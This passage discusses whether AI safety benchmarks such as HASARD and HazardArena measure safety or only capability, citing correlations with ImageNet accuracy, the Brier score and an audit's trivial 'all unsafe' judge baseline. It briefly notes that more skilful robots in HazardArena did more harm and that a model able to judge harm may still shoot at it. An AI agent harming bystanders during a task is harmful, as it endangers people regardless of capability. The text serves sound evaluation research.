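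It was hard to guess in advance which benchmarks had this problem. The researchers measured image classifiers' capability by their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs. Two tests of robustness correlated very differently with that accuracy. Performance on unusually difficult natural photographs had a correlation of 98 per cent, while resistance to small, deliberately misleading changes in the pixels had a correlation of −42 per cent.

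A safety score based on images could easily reflect how well an agent sees as well as how it weighs harm. If a better vision network helps the agent tell bystanders from targets, the agent can earn more reward within the same cost budget, even if it weighs harm as before. A researcher who changed the safety algorithm and the vision network together might credit the algorithm with the whole improvement.

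Keeping the network the same in every comparison would prevent this, but Ren and colleagues doubt that such conventions last once a benchmark becomes popular. They prefer measures with the control built in. Their example is the Brier score, a measure of predicted probabilities that combines how accurate the predictions are with how well the stated confidence matches the real frequency of success. Its correlation with accuracy on ImageNet was 98.5 per cent. When they measured only the match between confidence and frequency, the correlation fell to 15 per cent. HASARD could do the equivalent by publishing results from pixels and from state side by side, so that readers can see how much of an improvement also occurs when the agent doesn't have to interpret images.

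A safety score that correlates highly with capability is still useful, because anyone deciding whether to deploy the agent needs to know the total harm, including deaths of bystanders it didn't see. Ren and colleagues agree that more capable systems cause fewer random accidents. They are arguing about where safety researchers should put their effort, and *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the forum post that presents their paper, recommends problems that larger models won't solve. This is close to Leike and colleagues' reason for prioritizing faulty rewards. It is less convincing for a small agent that learns to see from scratch, because that agent doesn't benefit when larger models improve.

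Capability can also affect a safety score in the opposite direction, as in HazardArena, where the more skilful robots did more harm.

A correlation across models also can't show what would happen if one model changed roles. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (July 2026) points out that Ren and colleagues didn't rerun models as agents under matched conditions. This audit examines whether a model's score for judging other agents' behaviour can stand in for a score for its own behaviour. One of its controls is a judge that labels every record unsafe. If half the records are unsafe, this judge finds all of them and half its labels are correct. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, is 0.67, even though it reads none of the records. The same caution applies to vision, because a model that can correctly say whether a creature is within range of a barrel may still shoot the barrel.
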